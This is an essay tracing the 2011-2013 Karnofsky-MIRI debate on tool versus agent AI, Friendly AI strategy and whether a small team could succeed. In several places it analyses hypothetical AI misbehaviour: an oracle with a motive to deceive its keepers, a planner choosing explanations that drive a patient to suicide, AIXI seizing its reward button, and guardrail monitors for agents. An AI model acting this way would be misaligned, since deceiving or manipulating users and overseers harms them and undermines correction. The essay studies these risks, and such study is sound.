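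To show that SI's work was almost worthless, Karnofsky needed something like a 99% chance that an AI launched by SI would end in disaster, but he could show that the work was harmful with a much lower figure. If the chance was 90%, for example, a default path with a 50% chance of disaster would be better.

### Objections 2 and 3

A year later, Karnofsky made the distinction between tools and agents his second objection to SI. He thought that if a program calculated the best action in a separate step, as most or all modern software did, its programmers could choose whether it reported that action or executed it. IBM's Watson, for example, competed as an agent on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top answers with a score beside each.

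SI had discussed a similar idea under the name "Oracle AI", but Karnofsky considered his tool different. SI's oracle was usually a confined agent with goals of its own, and therefore a motive to deceive its keepers. His tool would have no overall goal. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first, but it would have no reason to trick anyone. He complained that SI and the writers it cited assumed that an AGI would be an agent. A paper by Steve Omohundro that people had often referred him to began by defining an AI as a system that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them.

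He answered some objections in advance. Some people had told him that an AGI would arise by rewriting its own code and would therefore have to be an agent. He thought a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement and become a better tool. Others feared that a tool would do dangerous things to collect data. He said it could treat its data as fixed and explain to its users what further data would help and how to get them.

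The remaining reply was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky thought that anyone who did this would be ignoring common sense about safety out of greed, and was unlikely to slow down to add Friendliness theory. He thought such people had to be stopped from launching unsafe agents.

This last answer supports Karnofsky's argument more than he pointed out. SI's theory can only affect builders who use it. If reckless builders ignore it, and careful builders would otherwise have made a tool and tested it, then the theory's main effect is to persuade careful people to launch an agent. SI could set off Amodei's bomb this way. But Karnofsky left out a group in between, who intend to build agents anyway and would gladly make them safer if it took little extra effort. For them, a partly successful theory could reduce the risk.

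He also did not rule out building an agent. He expected a tool-AGI to help so much with thinking about Friendliness that it would make all earlier work on the subject redundant. People could also use the tool to test a utility function safely before giving that function to an agent. In his view, SI was attempting the hardest part first, without the tool that would help most.

Karnofsky's third objection was that SI's scenario required many particular things to happen. Before anyone built an AGI, specialised programs might improve so much that they changed the world beyond recognition, or let people prepare for AGI far better than SI could. "Intelligent" and "Friendly" might also turn out to be much the same in practice. He had the impression that Apple's programmers could judge the intelligence of Siri, its voice assistant, only by how helpful it was to people, so a successful AGI project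 might produce helpfulness along the way. He thought there was an over 90% chance that SI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

This estimate is separate from his other figure above 90%, the chance of disaster if SI did launch its machine. Given both estimates, his conclusion was conditional. He called SI's approach "far more dangerous than the standard approach", but thought its work would most likely have no effect.

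### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser answered that Objection 1 "punts to objection #2". He agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, and said that SI had spent much of its effort showing people why the first 20 solutions they thought of would fail. He added difficulties to Karnofsky's list, such as that the smartest and most careful researchers alive might still not be smart enough, or that the whole idea of a Friendly AI might be incoherent. But he argued that a small chance of survival was better than none. Without a safer alternative, these difficulties would show only that Friendliness theory could reduce the risk by a limited amount, which SI had been saying all along.

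Muehlhauser was right about the structure of the argument, and Karnofsky had said much the same in his post. But Muehlhauser oversimplified a little, because "better than none" assumes that the default path offers no chance of survival. Karnofsky replied that even if tools turned out to be no safer, there might be other approaches SI had not thought of, including some that only future progress in AI would make possible. If the particular approach SI was promoting was worse than the others, promoting it was a problem. Muehlhauser held to his point and said the two seemed to be talking past each other.

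He also argued that even safe tools would not be enough, because the power of agents gives people an incentive to build them. Even if six teams were careful enough to stop at tools, a seventh might build an agent and destroy the world. This is a good reason to doubt that the default path is safe, but it is a reason to support SI only if SI could do something about the seventh team.

### Hidden faults in a planning oracle

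Yudkowsky responded to the tool proposal in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He called Karnofsky's design a "planning Oracle" and argued that it sounded safe only because Karnofsky had described it in English. A programmer would have to turn "show the user the consequences" into mathematics. One way might be to have the machine choose whichever explanation brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth, but then it would be choosing its words for their effect on the user.

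He first pointed out that Karnofsky's code searches every possible action, which no real program could do. A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 3,000 years. Even Google Maps has to use shortcuts instead of examining every route, and an AGI would too. The plan it found would depend on those shortcuts as well as on what the user had asked for.

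The user would then have to judge the plan. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn and someone asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Similarly, the machine might offer a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people couldn't check that the protein folds as predicted. Karnofsky could fairly answer that people can test a plan they don't fully understand, for example by making the protein in a laboratory and trying it on cells. But such tests don't help with a plan that changes the whole world at once, or one that does its damage only after a long delay.

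Designers might respond by requiring explanations that people can understand and that turn out to be correct. Yudkowsky used an example from a reader, Viliam Bur, to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine replies that the disease is incurable and the patient will certainly die soon, and it claims 99.999% reliability. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The prediction has come true and the treatment has cost nothing, so the answer scores very well. If the designers instead score answers by the patient's outcome, the machine may give a false answer because believing it leads the patient to act in the way that scores best.

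The example doesn't quite fit the design Karnofsky proposed. His program searches over actions for the user to take, then describes the one it selects by a fixed procedure that nobody has tuned to produce a particular reaction. The suicidal patient becomes possible once the program also searches over explanations. Yudkowsky's case is therefore strongest for plans too complicated for a fixed procedure to make understandable, which are also the plans for which people would most want a superhuman planner.

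A fixed description can mislead people too. *Tools versus agents* imagines a tool that has misunderstood its instructions and produces a long list of plans, many of them for lobotomising everyone. If the plans were labelled that way, users would see the mistake and could correct the tool, perhaps several times, until good plans rose to the top. But a real plan of this sort would be a set of instructions that each look harmless, such as running one algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and sending an email to a politician. The users would have to work out what the steps would lead to, or trust the tool's own summary.

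Yudkowsky concluded that a tool AI needs the same experts as an agent. He compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that a specialist who uses machine learning to sell oranges could not use it to sell bananas. He argued that either kind of AI would need a model of the world, a way of planning and some way of identifying what its user wants, and that someone would have to check the mathematics for what could go wrong. If tools were the safest option, it would take a specialist to establish that. Karnofsky was unpersuaded. He thought that if tool AI resembled ordinary software development, safety would depend mostly on the developers' competence and care, and it was unclear what an outside team of Friendliness specialists would add.

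Yudkowsky was right that if tools have subtle dangers, it is useful for someone to study them. But Karnofsky had objected to a narrower plan, which was to prove an agent Friendly and then launch it. A group that studied every design and was willing to recommend tools would be doing broader work. Karnofsky made this distinction too, and said that the more broadly SI described its mission, the harder its progress would be to measure and the more impressive he would expect the organisation to be.

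### The test case of AIXI

Since so much depended on what "report" meant, Karnofsky suggested discussing an exactly defined design, and chose AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program that is n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program 10 bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. It uses this weighted mixture to predict what will follow each possible action, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Yudkowsky had praised Hutter for defining AIXI so clearly that Hutter could see, after talking to people at SI, that it would kill its users and seize control of its reward button.

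Karnofsky proposed turning an efficient approximation of AIXI into a tool. In the comments on the *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* he described the procedure:

- **A.** Write a program that computes the best policy, prints it in readable form and answers questions about its effects, but has no means of carrying it out.
- **B.** Examine the policy, and keep adjusting the program until the policy looks safe and desirable.
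- **C.** Have something other than the AIXI program carry out the policy.
- **D.** Repeat this until the program reliably produces safe policies, and only then consider automating more of the process.

He claimed that this was better than developing Friendliness theory before anyone had a working AGI, because developers could learn from experiments.

Yudkowsky replied that AIXI was unsuitable for this. It predicts and scores only its own future inputs, such as the signals from a camera. One program inside it might represent the world as atoms, and another might represent it as something no human would recognise. Nobody could simply tell AIXI to cure a disease, because its formula refers only to signals. He said that researchers could not yet solve even a toy version of the problem. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and a glider is a small pattern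 that travels across it. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody knew how to specify a program that would try to make gliders without first fixing how the program must represent the grid.

He also thought that "What will be its effect on ___?" was a much harder question than it looked. Suppose there are two ways to get his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A machine that doesn't know people value music may not mention the loss. If it lists every physical change instead, the list will never end. Choosing which effects to mention requires knowing what people care about, which is much of what Friendliness theory was supposed to find out.

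This seems to be Yudkowsky's best objection, because it applies to any tool that gives summaries, even one whose internal workings are harmless. Users can ask further questions, but only about effects that occur to them. Tools still have an advantage, though, because a person has a chance to notice what a summary omits before anything happens.

Karnofsky accepted that these were difficult problems but pointed out that developers had solved similar ones before. Google Maps has limited inputs and doesn't think as he does, yet it makes good predictions about the world and displays them in a way he can understand. Yudkowsky objected to arguing from the analogy. He said that everyone who discusses AI has a favourite comparison, and called the resulting arguments "reference class tennis". He noted that the winning entry in Netflix's contest to improve its film recommendations had combined 107 algorithms,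 and that it would be much harder to discover why it recommended a film than why Google Maps chose a route. Yudkowsky wanted people to be able to understand at least some parts of a Friendly AI. He expected this to be perhaps 30% of the total difficulty, and thought his own plans might fail there.

The exchange ended soon afterwards. Karnofsky found it plausible that building an AGI would differ greatly from building normal software, but he didn't see why this would favour proving a design safe before running it. He asked SI for examples of existing algorithms that developers had been unable to build in the tool-like way. Another reader suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software. In a last summary, Karnofsky wrote that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about a technology whose details nobody knew, and that he saw no clear way to settle the matter.

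### When an attempt increases the risk

A simple formula makes it easier to see where Karnofsky and SI disagreed. Neither side wrote one, so this formula and its numbers are only an illustration. Let a be the chance that the Friendly AI project launches the first AGI, and q the chance that its launch goes well. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if somebody else launches first and the project never existed. Let e be any extra risk that the project creates if somebody else launches first, for example by drawing other people into building agents.

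Without the project, the risk is p. With it, the risk is a(1 − q) + (1 − a)(p + e). Subtracting the first from the second gives the change that the project makes:

change in risk = a(1 − q − p) + (1 − a)e

Suppose that the project has a 5% chance of launching first and a 10% chance of success if it does.

| Risk on the default path (p) | Extra risk when others launch first (e) | Change in total risk |
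|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | +0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0 | −0.0045 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | +0.007 |

In the first row, the project increases the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points, because it may replace a fairly safe launch with a very dangerous one. In the second row, it reduces the risk by a little under half a point, because almost any alternative to the default path is an improvement. When e is zero, the project reduces the risk if and only if p is greater than 1 − q. A project with a 10% chance of success is therefore worth attempting only if the default path has more than a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe.

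Karnofsky had put the chance of disaster above 90%, so he would accept a q below 0.1. He did not publish a value for p, but he thought that tools, though dangerous, were much safer than agents, so the first row roughly represents his view. He would probably have set *a* far below 5%. If *a* is one in a thousand, the first row gives an increase of only 0.0006, which fits his belief that SI's work would most likely make no difference.

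SI would put p close to 1, because it expected an AGI to be Unfriendly unless its designers took great care, and saw few people taking such care. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky tells Karnofsky and others that civilisation does not seem to be handling the problem on its own and that he doesn't expect this to change. He had also questioned whether Karnofsky could know that q was so low. If q were 0.5, the project would be worth attempting whenever the default risk was above 50%.

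Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, but that figure includes futures in which nobody builds an AGI, so his value of p would have been higher. If it was still only 0.3, he should have wanted a project to have a better than 70% chance of success before letting it launch anything. To justify the plan, one has to think that the default path is more dangerous than the project's own launch, not just that AI is dangerous.

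The third row shows that even people who do think so could increase the risk by trying. The default path there is 95% likely to end in catastrophe, and the project's 5% chance of launching first reduces the risk slightly. But one percentage point of extra risk when someone else launches first outweighs that benefit. With these numbers, anything over about a quarter of a point would be enough, because the project has a 95% chance of not launching first, and it then affects the risk only through its influence on other builders. Karnofsky's complaint that SI encouraged people to focus on agents is a claim that e is positive. A safety organisation could also increase e by speeding up the whole field.

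SI's supporters would say that e is negative, since other builders might adopt SI's theory or at least take its warnings seriously. If e is −0.01 in the third row, the total risk falls by 0.012, and nearly four fifths of that reduction comes from the effect on others. The quality of a small organisation's planned AI may therefore matter less than how others respond to hearing about it.

The formula also assumes that the project will launch if it gets the chance. The team that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky described would study several designs and might decide not to launch, which would lower a and raise q. That would help if the team could tell when it was likely to be wrong. In his first objection, Karnofsky described a confident team, so he supposed that it would launch.

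### What became of the default path

Karnofsky had called it overwhelmingly likely that the first AGI would work like Google Maps, because nearly all software did. Yudkowsky thought this was true only of the software people notice. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, and cars adjust their fuel mixture without first suggesting the change to the driver. Programs that trade shares in microseconds cannot wait for a human to approve each order. People often leave themselves out of such decisions because their input isn't worth the delay.

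The writer Gwern Branwen developed this into a general argument in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argued that agents have an economic advantage because a system that can act does not have to wait for a slower and less capable person. Being able to act also makes a system better at thinking, Branwen argued, because it can choose which data to learn from, decide how long to work on a question, run experiments and look things up. A developer who wants only good answers therefore has a reason to give the system some control over how it finds them. If this is right, developers can keep Karnofsky's separation between calculating and acting, but doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and competition will gradually push them to abandon it.

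For some years the evidence was mixed. The large language models of the early 2020s could discuss almost any subject, but they mostly produced text for people to read. Looking back at the dispute in April 2023, one commentator was tempted to call it a draw, because the systems were far more general than Karnofsky's side had expected and far less like agents than SI's side had expected. Another thought the field was plainly heading towards agents. He said he would admit to having been very wrong if, after five more years, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions without a human.

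Engineers turned language models into agents with much the same loop that Tallinn had described in 2011. A short program prompts the model for a command, carries it out, adds the result to the text and repeats. Early versions often got stuck, but developers then trained models specifically for this. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes reasoning and agents as extensions of the same branch of technology that produced the first GPT models. By 2026 agents are in wide use. They write and run software, browse the web and operate other programs, often for hours and sometimes in teams, without a person approving each step.

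Karnofsky was right that the same system can often run as either a tool or an agent, and many people still use language models only for advice. He was wrong about what reasonable people would find tempting. His argument considered a greedy programmer who would ignore all safety research, but it left out developers like the several companies that sell agents and also do a great deal of that research.

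This weakens his case, because he had argued that SI's plan was worse than a world of tools, and developers have since built agents. But it doesn't show that SI was right about p. Nobody wrote down a utility function for the agents of 2026 and proved it Friendly, and their developers can test and correct them before building stronger ones. Karnofsky's "standard approach" included both that kind of experiment and the restriction to tools, so he would now have to defend his conclusion on the basis of experiment alone.

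Some researchers still want to build the tool. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, later that year to develop it. One part of the system would generate theories that might explain the available data and give each a probability, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. The system would try to explain the world without acting in it, and without trying to please people or imitate them. Bengio and his colleagues, like Karnofsky, hope that such a system could help researchers work out how to make AI safe.

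The Scientist AI proposal takes the main danger of Karnofsky's tool AI more seriously than he did in 2011. He imagined a planner that recommends how to achieve a goal, and a short program that carried out its recommendations would turn it into an agent. The Scientist AI would mainly estimate whether statements are true. It would also attach a realistic estimate of uncertainty to its answers, making it less likely to give a patient a confident but false prognosis. But someone could still ask it which of a thousand actions is most likely to achieve a goal, and write a program to carry out that action. Its design cannot prevent this, so its owners would have to control who uses it and how.

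In case others keep building agents, Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause serious harm and block the action if that probability is too high. A company could then keep the commercial advantages of agents that Branwen described while a non-agent checks their actions. The guardrail would need to recognise a dangerous plan even when each step looks harmless, such as funding a laboratory or sending an email, and do so quickly enough that companies were willing to leave it switched on.

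## 2011 to 2013: whether a small team could succeed where mainstream researchers had not

The chance that a Friendly AI launch goes well depends partly on who launches it. Karnofsky put the risk of disaster above 90% even if 100 outstanding people had checked the team's argument and been satisfied. SI was far from meeting that standard in 2011, and he doubted that it was the right group to do so.

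### The February 2011 interview

SI was spending about $500,000 a year, including about $80,000 on Yudkowsky's salary, according to Karnofsky's notes from interviewing Jasen Murray and other staff. Another $15,000 a month paid for a programme that brought promising people to work with SI for a few months. SI had received between $500,000 and $700,000 from donors and other sources over the past year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel.

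Only part of this money paid for research on Friendliness. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences, his long series of online essays on rationality, into two books. Michael Vassar, another senior staff member, was planning a panel of experts to interpret confusing research on subjects such as nutrition, partly to show that "skill at making sense of the world" exists. Others were writing papers to raise SI's standing among academics.

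Karnofsky told the staff that he knew too little about AI to rely much on his own intuitions, so he looked at how people who "ought to know better" had responded to SI's arguments. The famous ones had mostly ignored them, while those he knew personally mostly disagreed with SI for much the same reasons he did. Many impressive people had spoken at SI's conference, the Singularity Summit, but few of them said they supported SI's mission or thought it could succeed.

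SI's staff mentioned Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had found none. In his exchange with Karnofsky that May, Tallinn brought up Moshe Looks, whom he called the lead AGI developer at Google. They discussed Looks's remark at a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

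Karnofsky also wanted to see achievements of a kind that many people attempt and few manage. SI had no patents or commercial products, and he doubted that its philosophy publications were relevant. He thought that if SI's people had rare insight, they should be able to turn some of it into a success that outsiders could recognise, even though he didn't think building a Friendly AI required such achievements. Trying would also test them against something other than their own intuitions. The staff said they had often changed direction. For example, Yudkowsky had started designing a programming language called Flare and then decided it was the wrong problem.

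Another reason SI did not sell inventions was that knowledge that helps people build AGI could help someone build an Unfriendly one first. Karnofsky suggested sticking to areas he considered harmless, such as speech recognition and translation. Translation was less harmless than he thought, since Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a 2017 paper on translating text. SI's caution was therefore reasonable, but it left donors unable to tell whether SI was withholding valuable insights or had none.

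### Overconfidence and the risk of a bad launch

In a May 2012 post excerpted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, Karnofsky now doubted that even SI's best-known supporters shared its views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which would be odd if he expected AGI to be catastrophic by default. The inventor Ray Kurzweil seemed to think safety would come from transparency and strong institutions.

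Karnofsky was also troubled that SI and its supporters appeared to consider themselves unusually rational, and that SI was setting up a separate group to train others in rationality. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he said that someone can write good essays about what makes a basketball player great without being able to play. He would have been more impressed by successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations. SI had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of its budget for the year, and he had seen no satisfactory public explanation.

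A donor might make many of these complaints about any badly run charity. They bear on extinction because Karnofsky expected overconfident people to blame disagreement on their critics' poor reasoning, hire people who already agreed with them, and trust their own untested theories too much. He linked this last habit to his first objection, in which a team launches an AI because it is sure of its own argument.

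Some invented numbers show how much a team's judgement could matter. Suppose one design in ten is safe, and any team would approve 99% of the safe designs it examined. Suppose also that a careful team would approve 5% of the flawed designs, and an overconfident team would approve 50%.

| | Careful team | Overconfident team |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed designs that it approves | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that it approves a given design | 14% | 55% |
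| Chance that an approved design is safe | 69% | 18% |

Both teams are equally good at designing AI, but the overconfident team is ten times as likely to launch something flawed. Outsiders can also learn very little from its confidence, because it would probably have been confident even if its design were flawed.

Other kinds of incompetence reduce the danger, because a group that can't keep track of its money is unlikely to be the first to build a superintelligent machine. Karnofsky would worry more about a brilliant team that was equally overconfident. SI's poor management and thin publication record therefore mainly support his view that its work would probably have no effect. Only the signs that SI overrated its own judgement support his view that any effect would be harmful.

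Karnofsky concluded that withholding money from SI was probably better for its mission than donating. But he thought the case for SI having some funding was stronger than the case for it having as much as it did.

### SI's defence of its record

Muehlhauser agreed with much of the criticism of SI's past management. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he described reforms such as a donor database, a strategic plan and closer checks on the bank accounts. He had no management experience when he became executive director, but he found that he could solve almost every problem by reading expert advice, talking to people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. When he phoned SI's official advisers, most of them told him nobody from SI had ever asked for their advice.

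Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run SI, and that the people he hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either. A reader familiar with several small charities said that this was normal, and that such groups often take years to learn things that seem obvious afterwards. Another reader was more worried that if SI had ignored the basic books on running a non-profit, it might also be ignoring basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. This suspicion is fair, though not strong, since Yudkowsky had spent years thinking about AI and had never wanted to be a manager.

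Muehlhauser admitted that SI's staff, including him, had often overestimated their own rationality. But he thought rationality, as psychologists measure it, was only a weak predictor of success. Karnofsky believed it was a strong predictor among people as privileged as most of SI's supporters. Muehlhauser replied that the studies he had in mind were of privileged Westerners. Even if Muehlhauser was right, SI still needed other evidence that its judgement was good. Muehlhauser had wondered whether keeping a small business going for five years might train people better than exercises in avoiding bias, because business owners soon find out about their mistakes.

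Muehlhauser had a better answer to the complaint that SI did little research. He said a serious Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem. SI had neither, so it had concentrated on building a movement through LessWrong, the Singularity Summit and Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that had attracted mathematicians and computer scientists. He thought commercial products would mostly distract SI from its mission.

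He conceded that SI had few impressive endorsements and said it had hardly tried to get them. He was more encouraged that the latest edition of the leading AI textbook spent several pages on AI risk and Friendly AI, and discussed Yudkowsky's work. The coverage showed that some experts took the problem seriously, but it wasn't an endorsement of SI's ability to solve it.

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky also argued that Karnofsky viewed SI's purpose too narrowly. They said the world needed full-time specialists in AI risk, whichever design turned out to be safest, and SI existed to employ them. In his reply, Karnofsky distinguished three possible missions for SI: building a Friendly AGI, developing a theory of Friendliness for other builders to use, or doing whatever seemed most likely to reduce the risk.

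Karnofsky agreed that some of his objections didn't apply to the broadest mission, but he expected the most impressive record from a group pursuing it, because donors would have to trust SI's judgement. He had enjoyed the Sequences, the fan fiction and the Summit, but didn't think they were enough. He also compared SI with every charity that asks for donations, whereas Muehlhauser compared it with the few that worked on AI risk.

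Wei Dai asked Karnofsky what achievements would qualify an organisation for the broadest mission, and how likely such an organisation was to appear within ten years if SI's donors saved their money instead. These questions are a good challenge to someone who only thinks SI is inefficient, because a mediocre group may be better than none. They are weaker against someone who thinks SI's work is harmful, since a lack of competitors would not make that work safer.

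### Plans for a Friendly AI team

In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), Muehlhauser described the "superhero mathematicians" SI hoped to recruit. They would need roughly the ability of an International Mathematical Olympiad medalist, and would also have to be altruistic, hard-working, trustworthy, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing AI risk. Commitment was important because anyone who left for Google or a hedge fund would take potentially dangerous knowledge with them.

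Muehlhauser suspected that almost no one on Earth qualified. SI would therefore have to find gifted mathematicians, teach them about rationality and AI risk, choose the most committed, and try them out for three months. He left open whether SI should host a Friendly AI team at all, but he thought preparing for one would be useful even if SI later decided against it, because the cause would have gained a better organisation and some very able people.

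Wei Dai commented that SI seemed to want one philosopher, someone like Yudkowsky, and a group of mathematicians. He asked how the others would catch the philosopher's mistakes, and thought SI should not build the team if it could find only one suitable philosopher. He also questioned the emphasis on commitment, because he thought a highly rational person would probably choose to work on AI risk but would be quite uncertain about that choice and ready to change course. He wanted recruits who strongly suspected that every idea was flawed. His criticism matters because SI proposed to select people for their devotion to a project they might have to abandon.

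### Whether the team could stop

Wei Dai developed this worry in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012). He had made an argument much like Karnofsky's in an earlier post, and he now started from a sensible reply to it. The reply was that even if our best current estimate is that trying to build a Friendly AI increases the risk, that estimate could easily be wrong, so someone should investigate properly before giving up. Wei Dai understood this to be the standard view within SI, except perhaps for Yudkowsky.

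He accepted the reasoning but pointed out that investigating is also dangerous. The investigators might be overconfident from the start. After years of work, they might be unwilling to stop because they didn't want to waste that work or were too attached to being Friendly AI researchers. Even if most of them decided to stop, a few might disagree, leave with what they had learned, and start an AGI project elsewhere. So whether it is worth investigating depends partly on how rational the investigators are.

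Several readers suggested ways to organise the team so that its safety depended less on everyone being rational. One mentioned a group writing software for NASA whose testers had a semi-antagonistic relationship with its engineers. Another proposed two teams, one trying to prove a design feasible and the other trying to prove it infeasible. Someone else suggested giving the feasibility study to a separate group that would not go on to build the AI, and so would have less to lose by concluding that the project was infeasible. These are probably the best replies to Wei Dai, because they rely on people having different biases rather than overcoming them. But separate teams can still make the same mistake, and none of these arrangements would stop a dissenter from leaving.

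Wei Dai liked how cryptographers choose standards, with dozens of teams submitting designs and attacking each other's. But he doubted that a Friendly AI organisation would ever have enough people or money to do this. When Muehlhauser called the suggestions reasonable in 2013, Wei Dai replied that all of them would at least double the resources needed and slow the team down, while builders who didn't care about Friendliness carried on as before.

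Muehlhauser was less sure than Yudkowsky that the institute should ever try to build a Friendly AI itself, and it was still years away from having a team to do so. He thought early research was worth doing partly to learn more about the problem, such as how difficult it was and how much of it outsiders could safely do. He compared this to starting a business, where the owner eventually has to stop analysing and start making the product, because that teaches things analysis can't. He also didn't think even Yudkowsky was confident enough to go ahead if evidence kept mounting that the attempt would probably end badly.

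That reassured Wei Dai only a little, because he worried less about Yudkowsky than about everyone who followed. The institute was encouraging talented people to work on problems it believed were safe to discuss in public. He worried that some would become interested in the mathematics for its own sake, publish, and attract others who had no interest in safety. If the institute later decided that the work was speeding up AGI, he asked, "how do you get everyone to stop?"

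Muehlhauser had no answer in that exchange, and it is hard to think of a good one. Testers and rival teams can prevent a bad launch by the organisation that employs them, but they have no authority over outsiders who have read its papers. Wei Dai had moved from the danger of the project's own launch to e, the term in the formula for the change in risk that represents the extra risk when somebody else launches first.

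The same discussion showed that outsiders had checked little of SI's reasoning. Muehlhauser said that in strategy meetings he regularly heard arguments that Yudkowsky and his colleague Carl Shulman had known for five years or more and had never written down. He had tried many ways to get these arguments written down, mostly without success. Wei Dai called the situation crazy and pointed out that nobody outside could review arguments that only a few people had heard. This supports Karnofsky's complaint about feedback loops. SI could have invited criticism of its strategy without publishing anything useful for building an AGI.

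### The record of philosophy

Shulman had described a good team as one that would demand very high standards of proof, recognise the limits of its own abilities, and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Wei Dai replied in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013) that a team with such standards could probably never launch anything.

His argument relied on the "outside view", which means predicting how an attempt will go from how similar attempts have gone rather than from its own details. A Friendly AI would have to assume answers to many philosophical questions. For example, if it simulates people to predict them, it needs a criterion for when a simulation is detailed enough to count as a person. Some of its assumptions might govern the world permanently. But philosophers have almost never settled an important question so completely that they agree nothing remains to be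 said. A team that believed it had settled many such questions would therefore probably be wrong about at least one.

A team is much more likely to make a mistake when it has to answer many questions. If it has a 90% chance of being right on each of ten independent questions, it has only a 35% chance of being right on all of them. For a 90% chance of getting all ten right, it would need to be about 99% reliable on each.

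A reader objected that philosophy's record was misleading because solved philosophical problems tend to become part of a science, so the problems we still call philosophy are the unsolved ones. Galileo and Newton, for example, thought of their work as philosophy. Wei Dai replied that the problems that moved into science were mostly ones whose answers people could check by experiment or mathematical proof. The questions in a Friendly AI design did not seem to be like that. This answers most of the objection, although nobody can be sure in advance which questions will turn out to be checkable.

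Yudkowsky replied that other philosophers' failures were little evidence about his own chances. He expected the true answers to fit on a page or less once people had cleared up their confusions, and he thought that most philosophers worked in ways he would never consider. He made an exception for Gary Drescher, who he said had solved the problem of free will the same way he had. Yudkowsky said he would be nervous if Drescher had then spent decades failing at a problem Yudkowsky intended to work on.

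Wei Dai pointed out that a short answer can be very hard to find. For example, the question of whether P equals NP, which concerns the limits of efficient computation, has a yes-or-no answer. He was also unconvinced by some of the answers Yudkowsky already had, including his account of what morality is. Even Drescher, when they last spoke, had not been highly confident in a view of decisions that Yudkowsky favoured. Wei Dai said he was afraid that Yudkowsky would get the answers wrong while believing they were right, not that he would fail and waste his donors' money.

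Yudkowsky may have been right that most philosophers were a poor comparison, but this would only remove a reason for pessimism, not give a reason for confidence. He had no verifiable record of solving problems of this kind, which Karnofsky had asked for.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked with the institute but disagreed with Yudkowsky on many points, gave a better reply. He doubted that anyone had to solve these problems beforehand to get a good outcome. People might build machines that pursue what their owners would want after longer thought, or that leave the owners in control to make choices later. Questions about morality could then stay open. Christiano said there are usually many ways to achieve something, so it would be surprising if all of them required the same impossible step.

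Wei Dai thought every approach would bring hard questions of its own. An AI inevitably influences people's options and choices, so it isn't clear what it means for them to remain in control. Christiano answered that people can often achieve something without being able to define it formally. Wei Dai also feared that less scrupulous builders would win while the careful ones were still working out how to keep control of each new system.

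Christiano's reply seems to deserve the most weight, because he questions whether the team needs to be so good at philosophy. But it does little to defend SI's original plan, since people who can keep correcting an AI have less need for a theory that is right the first time.

### The meeting of October 2013

Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on 27 October 2013 to discuss MIRI's strategy. He brought Dario Amodei, then a biophysics researcher at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there, both of whom had more technical training than he did. According to MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky concluded from civilisation's failure to handle the problem that MIRI should "just go do it".

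Karnofsky asked what Yudkowsky could do that academics could not. Both thought that academics often lacked what Karnofsky called "cause neutrality", which meant choosing a problem because it is important rather than out of habit or training. Karnofsky thought academics were brilliant once they had a problem to work on, but Yudkowsky believed they lacked several other things too. In his view, people who proposed ideas for Friendly AI hardly ever attacked those ideas afterwards, the way a computer security expert would. When he was starting out, he went through about ten failed theories before writing *Creating Friendly AI*, which he now also considered bad. He saw other people stop at their first theory.

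Steinhardt said that his own adviser often told him off for not criticising his own ideas enough, so at least one academic had that skill. Karnofsky said that researchers in a healthy field criticise one another, even if individuals are soft on themselves. Amodei objected that Yudkowsky's argument was circular, because he was trying to show that he had a rare ability but took all his evidence from a subject that hardly anyone else had studied seriously. When Amodei asked for an example from any other field, Yudkowsky talked about how well security experts were trained, which didn't show that he had the same skill.

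Yudkowsky said that he saw almost nobody doing the work and assumed this would continue, and that he wasn't relying on a theory of his own special talent. If the US National Security Agency turned out to have a secret project far ahead of his, he would accept that he had been wrong. This position is more modest than the one Karnofsky had criticised in 2012. But it explains only why somebody should attempt the work, and Karnofsky was asking whether Yudkowsky's team could do it well enough to be safe.

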